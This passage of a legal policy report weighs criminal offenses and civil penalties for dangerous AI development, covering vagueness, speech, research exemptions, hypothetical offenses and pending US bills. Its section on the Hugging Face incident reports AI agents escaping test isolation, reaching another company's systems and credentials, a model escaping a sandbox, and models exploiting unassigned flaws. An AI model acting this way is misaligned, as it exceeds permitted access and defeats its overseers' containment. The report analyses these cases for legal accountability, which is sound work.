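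Hall reports that prosecutors in England and Wales brought terrorism-related cases against 86 people in 2024, equaling the record set in 2017. Only two defendants were acquitted, and about half of the cases ended in guilty pleas. The main charge was planning an attack in four cases and concerned documents in 29, eight of which involved terrorist manuals. The conviction rate could mean that prosecutors choose their cases well or that the offenses are very easy to prove, but one year's totals are not enough to tell which.

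Individual cases give reasons for both approval and concern. Mason Reynolds, a neo-Nazi convicted under section 57, had a detailed plan for attacking a synagogue and a collection of material on weapons. But prosecutors also used section 58 against Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport and had an Al Qaeda manual. Hall accepts that the Southport attack was not terrorism and sees a risk of confusion when terrorism laws apply to people who are not terrorists. He also finds autism and poor mental health "remarkably widespread" among terrorism offenders. Chez Copeland, the young autistic man who experimented with explosives, had also faced a section 58 charge.

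Hall is generally impressed by how carefully police and ministers use their powers. He worries more that exceptional offenses will spread to ordinary crime. In 2025, the government included a version of the offense of possessing useful material in a bill against people smuggling. Governments could likewise use an offense meant to prevent human extinction against pirated software or unwelcome chatbots.

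A single official decision can also greatly enlarge an existing offense. In July 2025, the government banned Palestine Action, a protest group, under the 2000 Act. The Circuit (2026), a security trade publication, reports that terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain rose from 238 to 3,061 in the year to March 2026. Of these, 2,819 concerned support for the group, and the average age of those arrested was 59. The number of other terrorism arrests barely changed. Supporting a banned group is not a preparation offense, but a regulator who could add models to a prohibited list would have a similar power. Adding a model that a million people had already downloaded would make them all offenders unless the law gave them time to delete it.

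### Companies with licenses and people with computers

Many of these objections are weaker when applied to a company that has applied for a license. The company has agreed to inspections, can ask the regulator what a rule means, and can afford to prove what precautions it took. Investigators can also find its data center without searching anyone's home. The objection that these offenses punish safe conduct still applies if the company breaks a rule that serves no purpose in its case. All of the objections still apply to employees, who can go to prison and may not control the company's decisions.

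Licensing also carries a risk of selective enforcement. A government could investigate a company that criticized it while ignoring the same violation by a friendlier competitor. It would help to require regulators to publish their reasons for each decision, allow appeals, and inspect every large developer on the same schedule.

A person with a computer has much more to fear from a possession ban, because a copy of a model looks like any other file and enforcement would mean monitoring downloads, searching devices or relying on informers. Britain's port powers, which let police question travelers without suspecting them of anything, give some idea of the result. Hall reports that officers in Great Britain examined 2,501 people under this power in 2024 and detained 1,568 of them. He says officers rely heavily on searching phones and other devices, whose contents can take hours to copy. There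 are no published figures on how often officers copy them, and he recommends that the police collect these figures.

Selective enforcement is also more likely when the police choose among very many possible offenders. If a banned model were on a million laptops, officers could search only a few, and they would tend to find it on the laptops of people they already disliked or suspected. To prove a bad purpose, prosecutors would look through messages, browsing history and violent videos. Hall calls such evidence blunt, because a person may hoard disturbing material without planning anything.

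A legislature could avoid many of these objections by putting the duties on developers, data centers and companies that host models, and leaving individuals alone unless they intended a crime or knowingly put others in danger. Police could then do little about a reckless amateur with a dangerous model until they had evidence of an actual danger. That limitation hardly matters for models that can only help people write essays or simple programs. A narrow ban on unlicensed possession would be easier to defend for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, even though enforcing the ban would require some intrusive searches.

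## Fair notice, free speech and freedom of research

Legislators can ignore philosophical objections that an offense goes too far, but a US court will refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague to follow or that restricts speech without a good enough reason. Scientific research has less constitutional protection, so researchers depend mostly on exemptions that legislators choose to write.

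### When a criminal law is too vague

Between March 1975 and January 1977, California police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times. State law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give "credible and reliable" identification if an officer had grounds to stop them. Prosecutors charged Lawson only twice and won one conviction. The state's lawyers conceded that one officer might accept a name and address from a jogger without identification, while another officer might question him about his route.

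In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California loitering law as too vague. It held that a criminal statute must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Court considered the second requirement more important. It also noted that criminal laws need more certainty than other laws, but that judges are more lenient about business regulations. A criminal offense for AI companies would be both a criminal law and a business regulation, so both sides in a vagueness challenge could cite the case.

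Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to having a gun despite earlier felony convictions. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for people with three previous violent felonies, including any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors counted his conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. Judges applying this clause had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime and then decide whether it was risky enough. For the shotgun, they also had to decide whether to consider only an accidental shot or a later robbery as well. Justice Antonin Scalia asked "how remote is too remote?" in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down the clause after four earlier attempts to interpret it. The Court applied the same reasoning to a similar clause in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018).

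*Johnson* doesn't threaten the general offense of reckless endangerment. Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. But he rejected the government's argument that a law is clear enough as long as it obviously covers some cases. The Court had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have violated it. So Congress could not save a vague AI ban by pointing to one model that everyone agrees is illegal.

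### "Could lead to" superintelligence

In November 2026, Reason objected that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw models already in use. This objection is mostly about breadth. A law can be far too broad and still be clear, and if the bill plainly covers today's frontier models, their developers have fair notice.

Having trained their models before the bill passed would not help developers either. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia ban a man from keeping liquor he had bought legally, because the penalty was for continuing to possess it.

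The critique's vagueness argument is stronger than Reason suggests. Reason accepts that people could debate what it means to "greatly accelerate" AI research, but treats "automate", the other half of that banned trait, as straightforward when it is also unclear. For example, a model may write the code and run the experiments while people choose which ones to run. Jurors would disagree about whether the model had automated the research or only helped with it.

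The words "could lead to" in the bill's definition of a precursor may be vaguer still. If the six listed traits are the only ones that count, the phrase adds little and a developer can check a system against the list. If they are only examples, a prosecutor could propose a seventh, such as a very long memory. Jurors would then have to guess whether that trait might contribute to something nobody has built. The clause in *Johnson* had much the same structure, with a few listed crimes followed by a general phrase about risk.

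Prosecutors would fairly answer that a jury would be judging the defendant's actual model, not a typical one, but no test of the model could show how remote a possibility is enough to convict. A judge would probably avoid the problem by treating the list as complete, since courts usually resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Congress could avoid it more reliably by deleting "could lead to" and writing "any of the following".

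### Abilities discovered after training

A developer may understand a ban perfectly and still not know whether her model breaks it. That doesn't make the ban vague, just as a broken speedometer doesn't make a speed limit vague. The bill protects her through its fault element, which would require prosecutors to show that she was at least reckless about the model's abilities.

A fault element can also help with vagueness. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that requiring knowledge may make up for some unclear wording, because people who know they are doing something forbidden have less reason to complain of surprise. But proving that a developer knew her model sometimes deceived people does not help if nobody can say which deceptions the law covers.

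People who keep a model have a stronger fair-notice objection than those who train one. Suppose a student downloads a legal model, and a year later researchers find a way to make it break into well-defended networks. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because nothing about living in the city would have alerted her to that duty. The student could make a similar argument, but a frontier developer that follows every study of its own models could not.

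Measurable thresholds give better notice. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company can estimate a model's total before training starts. A company may not learn a model's test score until after training, so a threshold based on scores would have to allow time to report the model, as the select-agent rules do for unexpected discoveries.

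A developer who is still unsure could ask for an advance ruling. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act lets a company ask the Justice Department whether a planned deal would amount to bribery. The department has 30 days to reply, and a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. Companies have rarely used the procedure, perhaps because they must show prosecutors their plans.

No official could promise that a training run will not produce a forbidden ability. But a regulator could approve a developer's plan and guarantee that she would not face charges for an unexpected result if she followed the plan, reported the result promptly and stopped.

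### Article 7 of the European Convention

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retroactive criminal laws, and the European Court of Human Rights also reads it as requiring that offenses be clearly defined. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the court said that people must be able to tell what would make them liable from the wording of an offense and, if necessary, from court decisions interpreting it.

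The European Court of Human Rights expects more of businesses. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C, which French law reserved for pharmacists if they were "medicinal". French courts disagreed about which products were medicinal. The court still found no violation, because someone running a business can be expected to take legal advice and to be careful about the risks. Under this test, a frontier developer with a large legal department would find it hard to argue that a law was too unclear to follow.

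Prosecutors cannot use an offense of causing harm to punish mere danger. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), a privatization official had been convicted of causing "significant damage", partly because his decisions had put state assets at risk. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because he could not reasonably have foreseen that interpretation of the offense. A European country that wants to punish dangerous AI development before it does any damage will need an offense that expressly covers danger, as Italy's planned one does.

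### Letting a regulator define the crime

AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a workable offense would probably leave some details to a regulator. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to another branch, but it may let an agency fill in details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. For example, the Supreme Court has accepted an instruction to license broadcasters in the "public interest".

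The best precedent for a list of dangerous AI abilities comes from drug law. Adding a drug to the federal list of controlled substances usually took six to twelve months, and chemists used the delay to sell slightly altered versions of listed drugs. In 1984, Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a drug called Euphoria. Agents then found a laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who were convicted of making the drug.

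In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Toubys argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision creates a crime. The Court did not decide whether it must, because the guidance in this law was specific enough either way. The Attorney General had to consider how widely people were abusing the drug and what risk it posed to public health. To put it in the strictest category, he also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A temporary listing lasted a year, or 18 months if the permanent process had begun. Nobody could challenge the listing in court immediately, but a defendant could challenge it at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the Constitution required letting defendants do this.

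An AI regulator could use a similar power when researchers discover a new and dangerous ability. Congress would need to name the harms it wants to prevent, require the regulator to publish its findings, and set an expiry date for emergency listings. An instruction to prohibit "unsafe AI" might pass the ordinary test, but it would be at risk of being struck down if the Court adopted a stricter test for crimes.

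Gregory Pheasant tried to get the Court to do that. Federal prosecutors accused him of violating a regulation by riding off-road on public land at night without a taillight. The statute makes it a crime to violate any regulation the Interior Department issues under it but, as his lawyers Green and Hamilton (2026) wrote in their petition, identifies no other criminal conduct. A trial judge dismissed the charge. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it and refused to apply a stricter test to crimes, according to *Pheasant v. United States*, a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that supported Pheasant. Two judges dissented when the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in *United States v. Pheasant* (2025). In *The White Collar Appeal*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel called their opinions a roadmap for challenging any crime that depends on an agency's rules.

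On December 7, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear what was evidently Pheasant's case. Reason's *SCOTUS Passes on Another Nondelegation Case; Gorsuch Dissents* (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, and Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026) says that the dispute involved federal lands. The Court's refusal did not resolve the legal question left open in *Touby*. For now, the Ninth Circuit's lenient rule applies in California, where most frontier developers are based. A cautious Congress would still define the crime itself, such as training above a threshold without a license, and let the regulator adjust only the threshold.

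### Code as speech

An article by MTSU, a Tennessee university, explains that courts are especially suspicious of vague criminal laws that affect speech. Developers would argue that an AI offense affects speech because software is a form of expression.

Three cases about software give this argument some support. In the 1990s, the government restricted the export of encryption programs and counted posting one on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech. It ruled that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before publishing. But the full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear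 the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government can regulate code more freely than ordinary speech, because code also makes a computer do things.

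*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed the effect of that qualification. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and to restrict not much more speech than it needs to. Preventing attacks on hospitals would easily qualify as an important aim, but it would be harder to decide whether a particular ban restricts too much speech.

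### Training, keeping and publishing a model

A developer's free speech claim is weakest against limits on training. A limit on computing power applies whether the model will write poetry or run a power station, so it looks more like a factory safety rule than censorship. Developers could reply that a government can silence newspapers by restricting paper and ink, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on both. But that tax singled out the press, while a limit on large training runs would cover every kind of AI.

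The free speech claim is somewhat stronger for keeping model weights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that case to dismiss a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but not the charges of producing and distributing them. Prosecutors appealed. Even if the ruling survives, it protects private reading and viewing, and a model that can hack a bank has uses beyond those.

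Publishing weights has the best claim to protection, because researchers learn from them and build on them. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code, so the reasoning in *Bernstein* fits them badly. *Corley* fits better, and its result favors the government. When the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, it exempted weights that developers had already published. It abandoned the rule in May, before any court had to decide whether weights are speech.

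A court might demand a much stronger justification for a ban on publishing models if the ban is aimed at information they can give, such as how to make nerve gas, than if it is aimed at something they can do, such as hacking.

Courts have reached different results in cases about what AI systems produce. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech. The parties later agreed to settle. The same year, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a judge in California struck down a law on deceptive election content, including AI-generated videos. That case concerned people who used AI to make political jokes, so the speakers were clearly human.

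The Supreme Court may also trust Congress about dangers that have not yet materialized. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law forcing the sale of the app because of what the Chinese government might do with users' data. A frontier developer would have trouble arguing that the Court should accept Congress's predictions about data but not about loss of control, although Congress would need evidence for either.

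### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He admitted that he was restricting the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

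Other people then worked out much of the same information, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing it. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, so it is weak authority for blocking the release of a dangerous model.

Once one copy of a model is online, a court order against its developer achieves very little. That gives the government a reason to act before release, which is when free speech law restricts it most. A criminal penalty after publication is usually easier to defend than a licensing requirement, but it would come too late to get the model back.

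### Teaching people to make bombs

Congress took a narrower approach in 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which it passed in 1999. Teaching someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make one, carries up to 20 years in prison. But the prosecution must prove that the defendant either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knew that a particular recipient intended to use it for one. The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 that limits like these would help the offense survive a free speech challenge.

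The limits have made some cases hard to win. In 2003, Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist who had served time for arson, answered a question after a speech in San Diego by telling the audience how he had built a firebomb. Jurors could not agree on whether he meant anyone to use the information. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The man who retrained a biology model for a subway attack would be guilty if the model counts as information about making a weapon, which seems likely. A company that publishes a general model knowing that some stranger will probably misuse it would not be guilty. Congress could extend the law to people who are reckless about misuse, but it might then cover the publisher of a chemistry textbook, who also knows that a few readers may be dangerous. Courts would probably accept a lower fault requirement more readily for a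 model that can carry out an attack than for one that only describes how to do it.

### What protects research

The First Amendment protects American scientists when they publish and discuss their findings, but the Supreme Court has never recognized a general right to experiment. The Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information is speech, so a researcher could argue that the First Amendment protects experiments because they create information. But torturing someone for a password also creates information, and nobody thinks the Constitution protects that. A judge would probably treat training a model as conduct that the government may regulate for safety.

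Some researchers have been protected because courts found a law too vague, not because they recognized a right to research. Arizona once made it a crime to use tissue from aborted fetuses for medical "experimentation" or "investigation". In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000), the Ninth Circuit struck down the law because doctors could not tell when an innovative treatment became an experiment. AI research is at least as hard to separate from AI development, since the same training run may produce both a scientific paper and a product. A statute that treats them differently would have to define them by observable facts, such as whether the model runs in isolation and who can use it.

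Some European constitutions expressly protect research. Under Article 33 of Italy's constitution, art and science are free, and Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research. These guarantees have limits. In 2010, Germany's constitutional court upheld strict controls on genetically modified crops, partly because legislators may guard against risks before the science is settled. The same reasoning could support an AI law.

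Elsewhere, researchers rely mainly on exemptions. The US biological weapons statute explicitly allows "bona fide research." Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research, but a later attorney general could withdraw that policy. Copyright law bans breaking digital locks, and the Library of Congress allows an exception for security research. In 2024, the Library refused to add one for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior.

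A safety researcher who needs a deceptive model to study deception should therefore not count on a court to protect her from a ban on possessing one. The statute would have to exempt her, and the exemption would be much more useful if the statute specified in advance how to qualify.

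## Four possible offenses tested on the same cases

A few words of drafting can decide whether a law covers a careless company but exempts a careful researcher. Applying several offenses to the same facts shows this. The four offenses below are examples written for this report, and no legislature has proposed them in this form.

| Offense | Conduct | Danger required | Fault | Defense | Maximum penalty |
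|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed training | Starting a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations without a license | None | Recklessness about the size of the run | None | 2 years; companies pay up to three times the cost of the run |
| Containment breach | Breaking a rule that any model above a set test score must stay offline and under constant monitoring until the regulator approves its release | A significant risk of death, serious injury or the shutdown of an essential service | Knowledge of the breach; recklessness about the danger | The regulator approved the departure from the rule in advance | 10 years; companies pay up to 10% of annual revenue |
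| Risk of mass death | Any AI development | A substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing more than 50 people in one incident | Recklessness | None, but benefits and precautions help to decide whether the risk was justifiable | 20 years; companies pay up to 20% of annual revenue |
| Listed ability | Building a model with a listed ability, or modifying one to have it, outside an authorized facility | None | Knowledge of the ability | The ability was unexpected, and the defendant secured and reported the model within seven days of learning of it | 5 years; companies pay up to 5% of annual revenue |

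The unlicensed-training offense follows Germany's rule on nuclear facilities. The containment offense combines American hazardous waste law with the broad list of harms in Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The mass-death offense is reckless endangerment with a higher threshold, and the listed-ability offense adapts the rules on select agents. The figures of 10^26 operations and 50 deaths come from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would put frontier developers under federal oversight.

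The two abilities on the list are giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended networks without human help. An official test sets the limit for each, and the containment rule uses the same limits. A defendant who raises a defense only has to produce some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense.

### The five cases

Suppose all four offenses had been in force when these events happened. The Hugging Face incident is real, and the other cases are invented.

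- In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has a license, and its research computers count as an authorized facility.
- A university team removes the refusals from an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, and trains it on hacking problems to learn how dangerous such models could become. It passes the limit, as the team expected. The team keeps the model on isolated machines and monitors it constantly. The university applied for authorization five months ago and has heard nothing.
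- A hobbyist modifies a similar model at home to solve hacking puzzles. He has read that other people's modified models became very good at breaking into networks, but he never tests his own, which would exceed the limit.
- A licensed company runs the official test and finds that its new model gives novices too much help with biological weapons. A competitor is about to release a similar product, so managers publish the weights anyway.
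- Another company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it. The company has no license because an application would require test results, and it has never tested the model. Its managers know that some rival models of this size are dangerous hackers but have no particular reason to think theirs is. It is.

Nobody is hurt in any of these cases.

| Case | Unlicensed training | Containment breach | Risk of mass death | Listed ability |
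|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| University team | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Hobbyist | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Company that released a failed model | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Uncertain | Not guilty |
| Company that never tested | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

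### One wrongful conviction

The university team is guilty of the listed-ability offense even though it took every sensible precaution. The offense doesn't require danger, so using isolated machines is no defense. The seven-day defense doesn't help either, because the team expected the result. Only authorization would have protected the researchers, and the regulator never answered. A legislature could let universities start isolated work on hacking models while they wait for a decision. For biological weapons, where one leak could be disastrous, it might reasonably make them wait.

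The hobbyist is innocent only because he doesn't know what his model can do. That seems the right result for someone solving puzzles. But if he had run the official test out of caution, the result would have given him the knowledge needed to convict him. A prosecutor could also argue that a person who trains a model to hack must expect it to hack.

### Why OpenAI would probably escape

OpenAI's acquittal is harder to accept. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same break-in on purpose, he said people would likely call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But in this example, OpenAI had a license and kept its model in an authorized facility. No public account suggests that the model's weights left OpenAI's computers, although the agents' actions reached well beyond them.

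The containment offense comes closest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If the rule had required that kind of monitoring, choosing to run the test without it would have been a knowing breach.

It is less clear whether anyone knowingly broke the requirement to keep the model offline. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". But an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and OpenAI's timeline shows the agents getting back online on July 8, the same day it says the service they had misused was rebuilt.

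Prosecutors would also need evidence that somebody recognized the danger. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the ExploitGym research paper, published in May with authors from OpenAI. In the paper's tests, a model called GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the hidden answers that show a successful attack, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the one assigned. That was a warning about agents that ignore the intended route, but using an unassigned flaw in the assigned target is very different from attacking another company.

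Another OpenAI model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI described that escape publicly the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The escape would help prosecutors only if the people running the ExploitGym tests knew about it when they ran them.

Even with good evidence of what staff knew, the charge would probably fail because the known danger was to data, and the offense requires a danger to life or an essential service. If legislators added serious damage to another organization's computer systems to those dangers, OpenAI could well be guilty. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence fits the incident better than hacking law. A negligence standard would make conviction even easier, but ten years in prison would then be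 too harsh.

### The two careless companies

The company that released a failed model is not guilty of the listed-ability offense, because it built the model inside an authorized facility and the offense does not cover release. Adding the words "or releasing" would correct this drafting mistake.

The containment charge is stronger because the company's test result proves it knew it was breaking the rule. Prosecutors would still have to prove a significant risk that somebody would use the model to kill or injure people, but they would not have to show that dozens might die. The company also could not excuse itself by pointing to its competitor.

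For the mass-death offense, the jury would need a rough estimate of how likely a disaster was. Suppose 10,000 people download the model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to kill more than 50 people. The overall chance is about 1%, which a jury could easily consider substantial. But nobody knows whether each person's chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the overall chance is about one in 100,000.

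The company that never tested is guilty of unlicensed training, but it would have been equally guilty if it had tested thoroughly. It avoids the containment and listed-ability charges because it does not know what its model can do. Its managers had never considered a specific way the model might kill large numbers of people. They face at most two years in prison, while the managers who ran the test and ignored the result face ten. Ignoring a bad result is worse than not testing, but probably not bad enough to justify a sentence five times as long.

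### Moving a threshold

Suppose the company that never tested finds a more efficient method and needs only 3 × 10^25 operations to train the same dangerous model. It no longer needs a license, so it is innocent of all four offenses. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make it guilty again, but would also require smaller companies to get licenses for models that may be harmless.

A regulator would need the power to lower the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator who wants more power, but it means Congress would have to lower a threshold that has become too high.

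The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run along with those used in any later modification. If the unlicensed-training offense did the same, and the open-weight models in these examples had originally taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the university team and the hobbyist might both need licenses, even if each had added less than a thousandth of the total. The offense should therefore count only the operations that the defendant and anyone working with them add.

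### Changing the fault level

The listed-ability offense requires knowledge, and lowering this requirement changes two of the five results. The results for OpenAI and the company that released a failed model stay the same, because both built their models in authorized facilities.

| Fault regarding the ability | University team | Hobbyist | Company that never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
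| Recklessness | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

A recklessness standard covers the company that never tested, because its managers knew that a model of this size might have the ability. But it probably covers the hobbyist too, since he had read about similar models. Legislators could separate the two by requiring proof only of recklessness for companies that train large models, and proof of knowledge for everyone else. Changing the fault level doesn't help the university team, which needs a research exemption because it knew exactly what it had built.

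### Daily fines

Governments could deal with much of this conduct without prosecuting anyone. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing program before deployment. Developers who deployed a model without taking part in the program would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

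U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access.

That grace period works for a model on the company's own servers, but nobody can withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. The fine also applies only while a model "controlled by" the violator is available. A company that published its weights could argue that it no longer controlled the copies, so the most dangerous kind of release might bring the smallest fine.

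The size of the fines matters too. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years. A company just above that revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum fine is about 2% of that, and the minimum in S. 2938 is about 22%. The largest developers take in far more, so both fines would be a smaller share of their revenue.

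### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require large developers to register, publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors. The largest would also need continuing assessments by government-licensed organizations. Most violations would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these three is loss of control of a model, a term the bill does not define. If OpenAI's investigation on July 5 had given it reason to believe it had lost control, its report would have been due on July 8, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. It is unclear whether officials could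 have understood the report and acted on it in two days.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the provisional order, which is much easier than proving a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

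Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. This fits Ashworth and Zedner's preference for the least restrictive measure.

But one troubling clause would bar a court enforcing a final order from reconsidering whether the order was valid. The company could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., but if the clause also covers prosecutions, as its wording suggests, an engineer could go to prison without the trial court examining the order's validity. In *Touby*, by contrast, defendants could challenge an emergency drug listing at their own trial.

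Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would let developers with a strong incentive to release risky models decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The emergency power reduces this problem, but only for models whose danger officials recognize in time. The bill would also preempt some state requirements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this preemption targets frontier safety laws such as California's. A state licensing requirement for training dangerous models would probably be invalid, while ordinary reckless endangerment laws would survive because they don't single out AI developers.

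### The Senate draft and strict liability

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader government power to block the release of models it considers unsafe. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocked release in federal court, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might also be able to ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A power like this could have stopped the company with the failed biological weapons test from publishing the weights if the company had been required to show officials the result first. But it would not have affected OpenAI's unreleased research model.

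Strict tort liability requires neither a regulator nor proof of carelessness. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. Strict liability suits moderate losses that a company can afford to pay. It would give Hugging Face a simpler claim but would do nothing about the two careless companies until somebody was hurt. It is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, as Ramakrishnan's example of the bankrupt developer shows.

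| Tool | When it applies | What someone must prove | Consequence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Deployment without required testing | The missing compliance | At least $1 million a day | Introduced |
| S. 5061 | Release without giving the NSA access | The missing access | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act reporting rules | Before and after release | Breach of the rule | Up to $1 million a day | Referred to committee |
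| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | A halt; up to $10 million a day for defiance, or prison if willful | Referred to committee |
| Senate draft | Before release | Still under negotiation | Blocked release | No bill text known |
| Strict tort liability | After harm | Causation and loss | Compensation | No general federal rule for AI |

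None of the bills was known to have become law by December 5, 2026. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Senate talks were stalled in late September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

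### What a criminal penalty adds

Some companies would treat a civil fine as a business expense. Suppose a developer expects to earn an extra $2 billion by breaking a rule for 180 days. Warner's minimum fine would cost it $18 million, a fine of $1 million a day would cost $180 million, and even $10 million a day would cost $1.8 billion, which is still less than the gain. Shareholders would pay any of these fines, but an executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally.

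But a court would probably order the company to stop well before 180 days, and judges can already jail people for contempt if they disobey. A new crime therefore adds little against a company that is still openly breaking a rule. It adds more when the violation is secret or the damage is immediate, as when a company publishes weights that no court can recover. Even then, the chance of getting caught usually deters people more than the length of the sentence, so inspections and whistleblower protection might do more good than raising a maximum sentence from five years to ten.

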